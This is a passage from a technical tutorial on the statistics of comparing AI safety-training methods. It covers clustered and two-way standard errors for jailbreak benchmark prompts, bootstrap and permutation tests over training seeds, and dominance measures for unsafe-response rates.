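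The cancellation is not guaranteed. If method B's safety training covered some templates and missed others, its advantage would be large on the first group and absent on the second, and the differences would be strongly correlated within templates. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found something similar for subjects on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The paper compared neighbouring models in the top ten and called a gap resolved if it was at least 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six were unresolved when the differences were clustered by subject. Two gaps that had seemed comfortably resolved would have needed more than three times as many questions to be resolved after clustering.

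With an average of 859 questions per subject, even a correlation of 0.01 within subjects gives a design effect of 9.6. Slight differences in two models' strengths are therefore enough for clustering by subject to change the result.

### Which groups count as clusters

Kotawala's larger standard errors are the right ones if the claim extends beyond these 14 subjects, because they describe how much the gaps would change if someone drew 14 others. If the claim concerns only these 14, new questions would come from the same subjects, so differences between subjects would add no uncertainty.

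*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues for the principle that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatments. Correlation within groups is not enough to show that clustering is needed. For example, requests in one of SORRY-Bench's 44 risk categories probably have correlated scores, but a researcher who wants to know how a model would do on new requests in the same 44 categories should treat the categories as fixed. Clustering by category would instead address how the model would do on new categories, which nobody has defined yet.

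Qiu demonstrated the difference with MATH-500, a set of maths problems that he divided into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Results within a combination had a correlation of 0.40. Naive 95% intervals contained the full-set score only 58% of the time when each sample took its problems from just 12 of the combinations, but 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of combinations. The correlation was present in both cases, but it made the intervals too narrow only when the mix changed from sample to sample.

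The invented laboratory should cluster by template if it wants to generalize to templates that other people might write. If it cares only about its own 80 templates, perhaps because they are the known attacks on a deployed product, it can hold them fixed and count only the variation between requests within a template. That would reduce the prompt term to 0.00005, but the laboratory would have to limit its claim to those 80 templates.

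### Prompts that share a template or a request

HarmBench's human-written jailbreak prompts belong to two kinds of cluster, those that share a template and those that share a request. Each of the 1,212 prompts that Chang and colleagues used inserts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates, and both the requests and the templates recur. Clustering by template or request alone ignores the resemblance between prompts that share the other.

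*Two-way clustering* counts both. It adds the products of deviations for every pair of prompts that share a template, a request or both. Researchers can calculate it from three simpler variances:

$$V_{\text{two-way}} = V_{\text{template}} + V_{\text{request}} - V_{\text{naive}}$$

The first two terms come from the clustered formula, with prompts grouped by template in one and by request in the other. Both include each prompt's squared deviation, so subtracting the naive variance removes the double counting. This works when each combination of template and request appears only once. Otherwise, the last term should be the variance clustered by combination.

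If all clusters were equal in size, the design effect would be approximately

$$1 + (m_T - 1)\rho_T + (m_R - 1)\rho_R$$

where $m_T$ and $m_R$ are the numbers of prompts per template and per request, and $\rho_T$ and $\rho_R$ are the correlations between prompts that share only a template or only a request. HarmBench's prompts average 13.3 per template and 4.0 per request. If both correlations were 0.2, an invented value, the design effect would be 3.5 for templates alone, 1.6 for requests alone and 4.1 for both. The 1,212 prompts would be worth about 300.

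*Framing the Narrative* (2026) studied ideological mimicry by having language models answer up to 116 survey questions under each of 2,700 biographical profiles. Answers to the same question are related, as are answers under the same profile, so the study used two-way clustering. The large effects, such as that of the profile's ideology, remained significant with this clustering, but several small effects of race and age did not.

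The calculation for the invented laboratory assumes that no request appears in more than one template. Suppose the laboratory had put the same five requests into all 80 templates. Each request would appear in 80 prompts, and a correlation of just 0.1 between prompts that share a request would raise the design effect from 3 to 10.9 and the standard error to 3.9 points. The result would depend heavily on the choice of five requests, however many templates the laboratory wrote.

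### Clusters that nobody recorded

Many benchmarks don't record where each prompt came from. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the clusters from the prompts' text. They convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group the prompts whose embeddings are most similar.

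They do not fix the number of clusters in advance. Their Bayesian model starts with a broad range of possible numbers, centred on about half the number of prompts, and gives more weight to those that make the observed results more probable. All prompts in cluster $k$ have the same success probability $p_k$. If the model under test answers prompt $i$ in that cluster $r$ times, the number of successes follows

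$$x_i \mid p_k \sim \text{Binomial}(r, p_k)$$

The prior on $p_k$ is uniform from 0 to 1. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the cluster rates, so a cluster of 50 prompts counts the same as a cluster of two.

They tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for vulnerabilities, using two models with 2.8 billion parameters. The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the inferred number of clusters. Their method predicted results on held-out prompts with 4% to 73% less error than simpler methods. The inferred clusters also broadly matched groups made by hand.

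These results show that the clusters capture something real about which attacks succeed. Using them to compare safety methods depends on several further assumptions.

Clustering prompts by their embeddings assumes that similar text leads to similar behaviour. A request for how to kill a computer process and a request for how to kill a person may have similar embeddings, but a safe model should answer only the first. Conversely, prompts about unrelated subjects may succeed through the same trick. Giving every prompt in a cluster exactly the same rate is a stronger assumption, which Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing in future work.

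Weighting clusters equally changes what the score measures. Counting 50 variants of one attack as a single cluster is sensible if the writers included them by accident, but it makes the score less relevant to actual use if they included them because people use that attack often. In one of the tests, the plain average success rate was 0.31, the Bayesian estimate was 0.26, and the same approach with hand-made groups gave 0.20. These differences come mainly from weighting, and a more accurate standard error would not resolve them.

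The method's intervals also need careful interpretation. In the same test, the naive 95% interval ran from 0.22 to 0.40, while the Bayesian one ran from 0.24 to 0.28. Allowing for dependence normally widens an interval, but the Bayesian interval is narrower because it treats the prompts as fixed, in the sense used earlier. It describes the average rate of the clusters in the test and leaves out the chance that other clusters would have behaved differently, so it is too narrow for a claim about new attacks of the same kind.

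To compare two methods, researchers could use the embeddings only to propose groups of prompts, then check a sample by hand and enter the groups in Miller's paired formula. They could repeat the calculation with looser and stricter definitions of similarity to see whether the standard error changes much.

### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are few clusters. The formula measures how far each cluster is from the average of those same clusters. That average is closer to them than the true mean is, so the deviations are too small. With $G$ independent clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average $(G-1)/G$ of the correct value. With only one cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is zero.

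The estimate is also imprecise, so using 1.96 standard errors makes false positives more common, as it does with few training runs. If the clusters are equal in size and their averages are normally distributed, the chance of finding a significant difference when none exists is:

| Clusters | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 80 | 5.5% |

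Clusters of very different sizes make the problem worse, because a few large ones determine most of the result. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as a rule of thumb and reports a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. The invented laboratory's 80 equal-sized templates are enough for the prompt term, but its five training runs per method are a much more serious limitation.

With $G$ clusters, the simplest correction, CR1, multiplies the variance of an average by $G/(G-1)$. Researchers use it with a t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. This restores the correct false-positive rate when clusters are the same size and their averages are normally distributed. Another correction, CR2, adjusts each cluster's deviations for that cluster's influence on the estimate, which helps when sizes differ. The *wild cluster bootstrap* generates artificial datasets by randomly flipping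 the signs of whole clusters' deviations, then compares the observed result with the results from those datasets.

Bellibatlu and colleagues needed such a correction because their 25 judges came from eight vendors, and models from one vendor often share training data and methods. Clustering the judges by vendor, with CR1 and a t distribution, multiplied the standard errors by about 1.4 to 1.6. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, but on two of them the team could no longer conclude that the reduction exceeded 0.02, their threshold for a practically important effect. Regrouping the items had changed nothing in the same experiment, so dependence between judges mattered far more than dependence between items.

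These corrections rely on the clusters in the test, and sometimes there are too few for them to work. In tests of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from ten templates, Qiu found that naive 95% intervals contained the full-set score 51% of the time, while intervals from resampling whole templates contained it 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, intervals from resampling whole repositories never contained the full-set score when all 40 tasks in the test came from one repository.

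Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the naive standard error by the square root of the resulting design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the tests with few templates or repositories. The method relies on the correlation being similar in the old and new data, but Qiu found that the correlation varied considerably between systems on SWE-bench. He studied single scores, so a laboratory comparing two safety methods would instead need the correlation between the differences in their scores, preferably from earlier runs of the same two methods on other templates.

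## Bootstrap and permutation tests over seeds and prompts

The standard errors so far come from formulas with one term for each source of variation, but researchers can also estimate them by simulation. In the *bootstrap*, they treat their data as a stand-in for the population it came from. A computer draws new datasets at random from the original, recalculates the result for each one, and measures how much the results vary. The bootstrap needs only the stored labels, so researchers don't have to train more models or sample more responses.

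The computer draws with replacement, so it can pick the same item more than once. A draw from five checkpoints numbered 1 to 5 might give 2, 5, 5, 1 and 3, in which case checkpoint 5 counts twice and checkpoint 4 is left out.

The units that a bootstrap resamples determine which sources of uncertainty its standard error includes. If the hypothetical laboratory resampled each method's 10,000 labels individually, it would get the same misleading standard error of 0.63 points as before. It should resample training runs and templates instead, because it treats those as samples in its claim.

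### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed the *Multi-Bootstrap* for experiments in which both the training seeds and the test examples are samples. To compare two safety methods on the same prompts, researchers would do the following:

1. For each method, make a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per prompt. Each cell holds the checkpoint's average unsafe-response rate on that prompt.
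2. Redraw the checkpoints with replacement, keeping the number the same.
3. Redraw the prompts with replacement. If the prompts form clusters, redraw whole clusters.
4. Average the selected cells for each method and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times.

The standard deviation of the resulting differences estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them give a 95% confidence interval. The share of differences on the wrong side of zero serves as a p-value for a one-sided test, which is used to test for a difference only in the predicted direction.

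In Python, the main loop for the invented laboratory is short. Here `A` and `B` are tables of average rates with five rows for checkpoints and 80 columns for templates:

```
for b in range(10_000):
    seeds_a = rng.integers(5, size=5)
    seeds_b = rng.integers(5, size=5)    # paired design: seeds_b = seeds_a
    t = rng.integers(80, size=80)        # the same templates for both methods
    diff[b] = A[np.ix_(seeds_a, t)].mean() - B[np.ix_(seeds_b, t)].mean()
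```

In a paired design, both methods use the same redrawn checkpoint numbers, which keeps checkpoints from the same base model together. In an unpaired design like the laboratory's, each method gets its own draw of checkpoints. In either design, the two methods share the same redrawn prompts, because drawing prompts separately would lose the benefit of testing both on the same ones.

Researchers can leave out step 2 for a claim about existing checkpoints, or step 3 for a claim about a fixed benchmark.

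Many experiments also use several fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining run. Sellam and colleagues redraw only the pretraining runs and average over all the fine-tuning seeds for each. A laboratory with three base models and two fine-tuned versions of each would redraw the base models and always keep each model's two versions together.

Redrawing the fine-tuning seeds too is unnecessary because the averages already include their variation. *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) compares six ways of estimating the variance of an average from grouped data. Redrawing whole groups gave nearly the right variance. Redrawing the groups and then the observations inside them gave too large a variance, while ignoring the groups gave one that was far too small. In the invented example, redrawing both the templates and the prompts within them would inflate the prompt term by about 12%.

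### What the theorem assumes

Sellam and colleagues prove that, in large enough experiments, the redrawn results vary around the observed result in the same way that the observed result varies around the truth. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- The training seeds are independent draws, and so are the test examples.
- A checkpoint's score is an average over examples.
- The scores have finite variance, which is always true of labels that are 0 or 1.
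- The numbers of seeds and examples both grow, in a fixed proportion to each other.

Prompts from a shared template break the independence assumption, but redrawing whole templates restores it if the templates themselves are independent.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy in practice. The theorem holds as the number of seeds grows without limit, but Sellam and colleagues could not establish how quickly the approximation improves, so the theorem guarantees nothing for five seeds. The proof also drops the seed-by-prompt interaction, which becomes negligible compared with the seed and prompt effects in a large experiment but may still matter in a small one.

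Sellam and colleagues' proof assumes that the score is an average, but they suspect that the method also works for other well-behaved scores. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) supports this by proving that redrawing rows and columns is valid in large samples for smooth functions of the data as well as for averages. A correlation is a smooth function of averages, so the conjecture is plausible for the bias score in Sellam and colleagues' main example. The 2018 proof doesn't cover that score exactly, because they calculate a separate correlation for each checkpoint and then average the correlations.

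### The gender-bias study

That example is the study of swapped pronouns in BERT described earlier. Each test sentence mentions an occupation and requires a model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. For every pretraining run, Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top of BERT with different seeds. They averaged the five classifiers' results, so the unit they resampled was the pretraining run.

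Most of the variation came from pretraining. The five-classifier averages for the original checkpoints had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining runs. When Sellam and colleagues ignored which run each classifier came from and averaged random sets of five, the standard deviation was 0.05.

The two comparisons mentioned earlier, each with 25 pretraining seeds per method and 1,000 redraws, gave these results:

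| Comparison | What they redrew | Change in bias score | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 extra steps on swapped pronouns, compared with none (paired) | Seeds and occupations | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Training on swapped pronouns from scratch, compared with the extra steps (unpaired) | Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| The same | Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| The same | Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

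The extra training lowered the average bias score from 0.423 to 0.261. A two-sided test would roughly double the one-sided p-values, for example from 0.132 to about 0.26. The p-value of 0.001 is imprecise because it corresponds to a single redraw out of 1,000.

For accuracy, Sellam and colleagues resampled the 720 sentences individually, even though there were 12 for each occupation. This probably understates the uncertainty, because sentences about the same occupation are likely to have related scores. It doesn't affect their conclusion, since they found no significant change in accuracy in either comparison.

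Another of their experiments shows why bootstrap p-values need care with few seeds. They compared BERT after one million and two million training steps, using five pretraining seeds in a paired design. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, longer training raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.4% (p < 0.001).

If longer training scores higher in all five pairs, it also scores higher in every redraw of those pairs. Only the redrawn test examples can reverse the difference, and a large test set makes that unlikely. But if longer training made no difference, it would still score higher in all five pairs by chance in about one in 32 experiments, and a bootstrap over seeds alone would then give a p-value of zero. Longer training may well improve MNLI accuracy, but five seeds are not enough to support a p-value below 0.001 without further assumptions.

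### Two errors that partly cancel

The Multi-Bootstrap is a *two-way bootstrap* because it resamples both the rows and the columns of a table. Its standard error has two opposing biases.

The bootstrap understates the variance due to seeds when there are few of them. Suppose a method has only two checkpoints, with rates of 28% and 32%. The usual formula gives their average a standard error of 2 points. A bootstrap sample contains 28% twice with probability 1/4, 32% twice with probability 1/4, and one of each with probability 1/2. The resampled averages are therefore 28%, 32% and 30%, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, so the variance is half what it should be. With $n$ seeds, the bootstrap multiplies the seed variance by $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.8 for five seeds and 0.67 for three. The same formula applies to prompts, but the factor is close to 1 when there are many prompts.

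The other error is that the bootstrap counts the interaction and residual noise up to three times. Some of this noise remains in each checkpoint's average, so it enters when the computer redraws checkpoints. Some remains in each prompt's average, so it enters again with the prompts. It enters a third time through the particular combinations of checkpoint and prompt that the computer selects. McCullagh gives the exact factor for a complete table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns:

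$$\frac{3mn - 2m - 2n + 1}{mn}$$

For five checkpoints and 80 templates this is 2.58. The average effect on the invented laboratory's calculation would be:

| Source | Correct variance | Factor | Bootstrap variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | 0.000360 | 0.80 | 0.000288 |
| Templates | 0.000300 | 0.99 | 0.000296 |
| Interaction, responses and judge noise | 0.000040 | 2.58 | 0.000103 |
| Total | 0.000700 | | 0.000687 |

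The bootstrap standard error is 2.62 points, which is close to the correct value of 2.65 only by luck. With three seeds per method instead of five, the bootstrap would give 2.92 points when the correct value is 3.11. With five seeds but one response per prompt, it would give 2.99 points when the correct value is 2.79.

Correcting only one error can make the result worse. Drawing four checkpoints instead of five from each method's set of five removes the bias in the seed variance. But that bias had been offsetting the extra noise, so the standard error rises to 2.78 points.

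This overcounting may have affected the gender-bias study. If its redrawn differences were roughly normal, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 for seeds alone, 0.041 for occupations alone and 0.057 for both together. Adding the first two variances would give a standard error of only 0.050. We would expect such a gap if the combined bootstrap counted the interaction an extra time, so the p-value of 0.132 may be somewhat too high. This calculation is rough, and the use of a correlation could also explain some of the gap.

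No resampling scheme removes the problem entirely. McCullagh shows that the unbiased variance estimate for a two-way table adds the mean squares for rows and columns and subtracts the one for residual noise. The subtraction can make the estimate negative. A bootstrap variance is the spread of a set of numbers and can't be negative, so a bootstrap whose draws don't depend on the scores can't always match the unbiased estimate.

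*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) extends the analysis to tables with missing cells and unequal variances. Owen found that the two-way bootstrap usually overestimates the variance only slightly in large tables, because the row and column effects outweigh the residual noise. If the excess matters, he suggests subtracting twice the variance estimated by a naive bootstrap, which resamples individual cells. This works for the sparse tables he had in mind, but in a complete table with only five checkpoints it would also subtract about two fifths of the real prompt variance.

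With few seeds, the interval would be too narrow even if the bootstrap standard error were unbiased, because the middle 95% of the redrawn differences extends only about 1.96 standard errors on either side. If researchers hold the prompts fixed and redraw only the seeds, nothing offsets the understated seed variance. In that case, if the checkpoints' scores are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true difference about 88% of the time with five seeds per method and 82% with three.

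For the invented laboratory, the bootstrap interval would run from about 0.9 to 11.1 points, compared with 0.5 to 11.5 from the formula with 23 degrees of freedom. A simple precaution is to take only the standard error from the bootstrap and multiply it by the critical value from a t distribution.

### Permutation tests

A *permutation test* measures how unusual the observed difference would be if the method labels were interchangeable. If the laboratory's two methods produced checkpoints with the same distribution of scores, any five of its ten checkpoints would be equally likely to have come from method A. The laboratory could divide the ten checkpoints into two groups of five in every possible way and recalculate the difference each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction.

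This doesn't require normally distributed scores or an estimate of the standard error. It does require the researchers to exchange the right units:

| Claim | What to exchange |
|---|---|
| Two methods on a fixed benchmark, unpaired runs | Whole checkpoints, in any combination |
| Two methods on a fixed benchmark, paired runs | The two checkpoints within a pair |
| Two existing checkpoints on new prompts | The two checkpoints' results on a prompt, or on a whole template if prompts are clustered |

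Exchanging two results reverses the sign of their difference, so statisticians call the test for paired data a *sign-flip test*.

The p-value depends heavily on which unit is exchanged. If the laboratory averaged each method's checkpoints and exchanged the results prompt by prompt, the p-value would be about one in a million. Exchanging them template by template would give about 0.002. Both p-values apply only to the ten existing checkpoints. Exchanging whole checkpoints compares the methods themselves, and should give a p-value near the 0.017 from a t-test on the fixed benchmark.

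None of these tests supports a claim about both new training runs and new prompts. Exchanging whole checkpoints keeps the prompts fixed, so it does not account for the chance that other prompts would have favoured the other method. Researchers need the variance formula or the Multi-Bootstrap to support a claim about both.

Permutation tests also have a smallest possible p-value, because a few checkpoints can be rearranged in only a limited number of ways. With three checkpoints per method, the six checkpoints can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every checkpoint from one method is safer than every checkpoint from the other, two of the 20 splits are that extreme, one in each direction, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/20, or 0.10. In a paired test with $n$ pairs, the differences have $2^n$ possible sign patterns, so the minimum is $2/2^n$.

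| Checkpoints per method | Smallest two-sided p-value, unpaired | Smallest two-sided p-value, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

In Yu and colleagues' comparison of DACE and MAGIC, the average gap was 12.8 points, but a permutation test on three checkpoints per method would give a p-value of 0.10. The p-value would be the same if the gap were half a point, as long as every DACE checkpoint still scored below every MAGIC checkpoint. The t-based interval of roughly 10 to 16 points is much more informative because it uses the sizes of the differences, but it depends on the scores being roughly normal, and three runs are too few to check that.

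A paired design has a higher minimum p-value because it allows fewer rearrangements. With five pairs, a sign-flip test cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however consistent the results, so researchers need at least six pairs.

The permutation test assumes that the two methods give the same distribution of scores, which is stronger than assuming the same average. If one method's safety varies more between training runs, the assumption is false even when the averages are equal, so a small p-value doesn't necessarily mean that the averages differ. Researchers who care only about the average should compare the spread of the two methods' scores before interpreting a borderline result.

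### When a formula is enough

For a complete table of average rates, a variance formula is a better choice than the bootstrap. Miller considers bootstrapping "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used", and a difference between two averages is a simple estimator. McCullagh also sees much less need for the bootstrap once a reliable variance formula exists. Researchers can add a term for training seeds to Miller's formula, as the invented laboratory did. The formula avoids both errors of the two-way bootstrap and works naturally with a t distribution.

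The bootstrap becomes worthwhile when the score is not an average, such as the gender-bias correlation or the violation ratio used to compare whole distributions. Deriving a formula for either would take much more work than recalculating it 1,000 times. But the bootstrap works poorly for extremes, such as the failure rate on a method's worst template, because the redrawn data can never contain a template worse than those already tested.

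It also helps with large, irregular tables. Owen tested it on about 100 million film ratings from Netflix, where some customers rated one film and others rated thousands. Sunday ratings were 0.02 points higher on average than Tuesday ratings, which could have been due to the particular customers and films in the data. When he redrew both customers and films, the difference was about eight times its standard deviation across redraws. A bootstrap that treated the ratings as independent would have understated the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000.

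When jailbreak prompts combine recurring templates with recurring requests, the bootstrap must draw checkpoints, templates and requests separately. Owen and Eckles (2011) study this case in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, redrawing each factor independently. If the bootstrap draws a template twice and a request three times, their combined prompt counts six times for each selected checkpoint. Residual noise can enter in seven ways instead of three: through each factor, each pair of factors and all three together. Researchers should therefore collect enough responses per prompt to keep that noise small.

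### What evalci covers

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library of the same name for comparing language models with these kinds of tests. The library reads a table of scores for individual test items, including files from two common evaluation programs. For models tested on the same items, it offers a sign-flip test, a bootstrap test and a test for yes-or-no scores. The sign-flip test tries every pattern of signs when there are 12 items or fewer and a random selection otherwise. For models tested on different items, the library can shuffle the model labels instead. A separate function resamples whole clusters to calculate confidence intervals.

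The library has no built-in way to handle training seeds. Its table has columns for the item, the model, the score, an optional subset of the benchmark and an optional number for repeated responses. An ordinary comparison therefore treats the items as samples and the checkpoints as fixed. If a researcher gave all five checkpoints from one method the same model name and entered their seeds in the column for repeated responses, the program would treat five training runs as five responses from one model, and the confidence interval would leave out the variation between runs.

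For a fixed benchmark, researchers can calculate each checkpoint's average score and enter the checkpoints as if they were test items, using the paired test for runs that share a base model and the unpaired test otherwise. To draw conclusions about new training runs and new prompts together, they would need to write the two-way bootstrap themselves or use the software that Sellam and colleagues released.

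Chandrahas demonstrates the library on nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 possible comparisons, he finds that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models are not significant. He calls three an upper bound because a paired test would have been more precise, but the individual answers it requires were not public. The bound holds if the questions are independent, but clustering by subject could make more of the gaps uncertain, as Kotawala found on MMLU-Pro.

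Random shuffling also limits how small his p-values can be. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest value the program can report is $1/(B+1)$. The other five gaps all have a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 1/10,000. This suggests that he used 9,999 shuffles and none produced a difference as large as the real one, so the true p-values could be much smaller. More shuffles would lower this limit, but not the minimum set by the number of checkpoints.

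## Comparing whole distributions with graded dominance measures

The methods described so far compare average unsafe-response rates. An average can favour a training method that usually produces safe models but occasionally produces a very unsafe one. In a second invented data set, methods A and B have these unsafe-response rates across five training seeds each:

| Method | Rates (%) | Mean | Median | Worst run |
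|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 | 30.0 | 30 | 34 |
| B | 20, 21, 22, 22, 44 | 25.8 | 22 | 44 |

Method B has the lower mean, and four of its five checkpoints are safer than any of method A's. But its fifth checkpoint is 10 points worse than A's worst. A laboratory that can do only one training run might reasonably prefer A.

A test of the means doesn't settle the question. The one bad run raises the standard deviation of B's scores to 10.2 points, compared with 3.2 for A, and Welch's 95% interval for B's advantage is −8.3 to 16.7 points. Even if more training runs confirmed that B has the lower mean, the laboratory would still have to decide how much an occasional very unsafe model matters.

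Similar disagreements occur in real experiments. In *Deep Dominance*, Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) compared two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, using thousands of runs of a model that labels words by part of speech. Ulmer and colleagues reproduce the results. Adam had the higher mean accuracy (92.2% against 91.9%) and the better worst run, while RMSprop had the higher median (93.5% against 93.2%) and the better best run. The runs also differed in their hyperparameters, so the spread is not all due to the training seed. Dror and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare whole distributions of scores.

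### First-order stochastic dominance

The strictest way to compare two distributions is to require one to be at least as good everywhere. Let $Q_A(t)$ be the $t$ quantile of method A's rates, meaning the rate that a fraction $t$ of its training runs do not exceed. Method B has *first-order stochastic dominance* over method A if

$$Q_B(t) \le Q_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

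and the inequality is strict for some $t$. Equivalently, whatever rate a laboratory chooses as its limit, method B is at least as likely as A to produce a checkpoint within it. Arza, Ceberio and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance*, use this second form.

When both methods have the same number of runs, researchers can check for dominance by sorting each method's scores and comparing them rank by rank:

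| Rank | A | B | B's advantage | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 26 | 20 | 6 | 36 |
| Second | 28 | 21 | 7 | 49 |
| Third | 30 | 22 | 8 | 64 |
| Fourth | 32 | 22 | 10 | 100 |
| Least safe | 34 | 44 | −10 | 100 |

Method B is ahead at four ranks and behind at one, so neither method dominates the other.

Even if one method had been ahead at all five ranks, that would have been weak evidence. When two methods have identical continuous distributions, a sample of $n$ runs from one dominates a sample of $n$ runs from the other with probability $1/(n+1)$ in each direction. In this case, with five runs per method, one sample will dominate the other a third of the time.

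First-order dominance also leaves many pairs of methods unranked because their distributions cross. For these pairs, graded measures describe how close one method comes to dominating the other.

### Probability of superiority and Cliff's delta

The *probability of superiority* is the chance that a random run of one method is safer than a random run of the other, with ties counted as half. Researchers estimate it by comparing every run of B with every run of A. Each of B's four good checkpoints is safer than all five of A's, and its bad one is safer than none, so B wins 20 of the 25 comparisons:

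$$P = \frac{20}{25} = 0.80$$

*Cliff's delta* is the share of comparisons that B wins minus the share that it loses, here $(20 - 5)/25 = 0.60$. It equals $2P - 1$ and runs from −1 to 1, where zero means that neither method wins more often.

The 25 comparisons provide less evidence than they seem to, because each of B's runs either beats all of A's or loses to all of them. The estimate therefore depends on four of B's five runs beating A's. Its bootstrap standard error is about 0.18, and the corresponding significance test, the Mann–Whitney test, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.13.

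The probability of superiority is easy to explain to someone who plans to train one model with each method, but it doesn't measure the size of the differences. If B's worst run had a rate of 90% instead of 44%, the result would still be 0.80.

### The violation ratio

The *violation ratio* does take the size of the differences into account. It divides the squared gaps at the quantiles where a method is behind by the squared gaps at all quantiles. For B over A,

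$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_{Q_B(t) > Q_A(t)} \big(Q_B(t) - Q_A(t)\big)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(Q_B(t) - Q_A(t)\big)^2\,dt}$$

With five runs each, the integrals become sums over the ranks in the table, and the ratio is 100/349, or 0.29. The ratio ranges from 0, when B dominates A, to 1, when A dominates B. The ratios for the two directions add up to 1, so the ratio for A over B is 0.71. Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán introduced this version in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* (2017) and worked out how the estimate behaves in large samples, which nobody had done for an earlier index of the same kind.

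Changing only B's worst run shows how differently the measures respond to it:

| B's worst run (%) | B's mean (A's is 30) | Probability of superiority | Violation ratio for B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 24.2 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 44 | 25.8 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 54 | 27.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 74 | 31.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

When the worst run is 54%, the mean and the probability of superiority still favour B, but the violation ratio favours A. Because the ratio squares the gaps, one gap of 20 points counts for more than four gaps of 6 to 10 points.

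Arza and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They list eight properties that a good measure should have, two of which are incompatible. The first requires the measure to reach its extreme values exactly when one distribution dominates the other. The second requires that changing a small share of the runs changes the measure by no more than that share. In their proof, one method dominates another until very good runs replace a tenth of the second method's runs, after which the second method dominates the first. A measure with the first property must then move from one extreme to the other, which violates the second property.

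The probability of superiority has the stability property but can't identify dominance. If two methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread and different means, the safer method dominates, yet the probability of superiority is below 1 because the distributions overlap. The violation ratio identifies dominance, but one run can change it a great deal.

A one-sided total of the gaps can also mislead in another way. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train a language model to have a better distribution of harm scores than a reference model. Earlier methods constrained only the average harm score. Theirs requires the unsquared gaps at the quantiles where the new model is better to average at least a chosen amount, so a model can meet the requirement and still be worse at other quantiles. In their tests, the method produced less harmful responses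 than training with a limit on the average.

The requirement does not guarantee dominance, though, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge for the measure it uses. A method can satisfy the requirement even if its tail gets worse. On the invented data, the measure would count 6 + 7 + 8 + 10 = 31 points of improvement for B, or 6.2 points per run, and ignore the 10 points by which B's worst run is worse.

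### Second-order dominance and tail averages

First-order dominance requires B to be as good as A at every quantile. A less strict comparison lets good results compensate for bad ones, as long as the compensation comes from runs that are themselves among the worst. Researchers average each method's worst run, then its two worst, then its three worst, and so on:

| Runs averaged | A | B |
|---|---|---|
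| Worst one | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| Worst two | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Worst three | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| Worst four | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| All five | 30.0 | 25.8 |

A method has *second-order stochastic dominance* if its *tail average* is at least as good as the other method's at every cutoff. Method B's tail average is worse than A's for the worst run, equal for the worst two, and better for the worst three or more, so neither method has second-order dominance. B would have had both kinds of dominance if its worst run had been 34% or lower, or if A's worst run had matched B's at 44%.

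Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, explain what the two kinds of dominance mean for choosing a model. Anyone who prefers lower unsafe-response rates should accept a first-order result. A second-order result is enough for people who are also risk-averse, meaning they consider a rise from 40% to 41% at least as bad as a rise from 20% to 21%. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, and both imply a mean that is at least as good.

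Ranking methods by their mean plus their standard deviation is a common alternative, but it can contradict dominance. Suppose one method has rates of 30% in both of its runs, and another has rates of 5% and 29%. The second method is safer in both runs, but it ranks worse because its results vary more. Its mean and standard deviation are both 17 points, for a total of 34, while the first method's total is 30.

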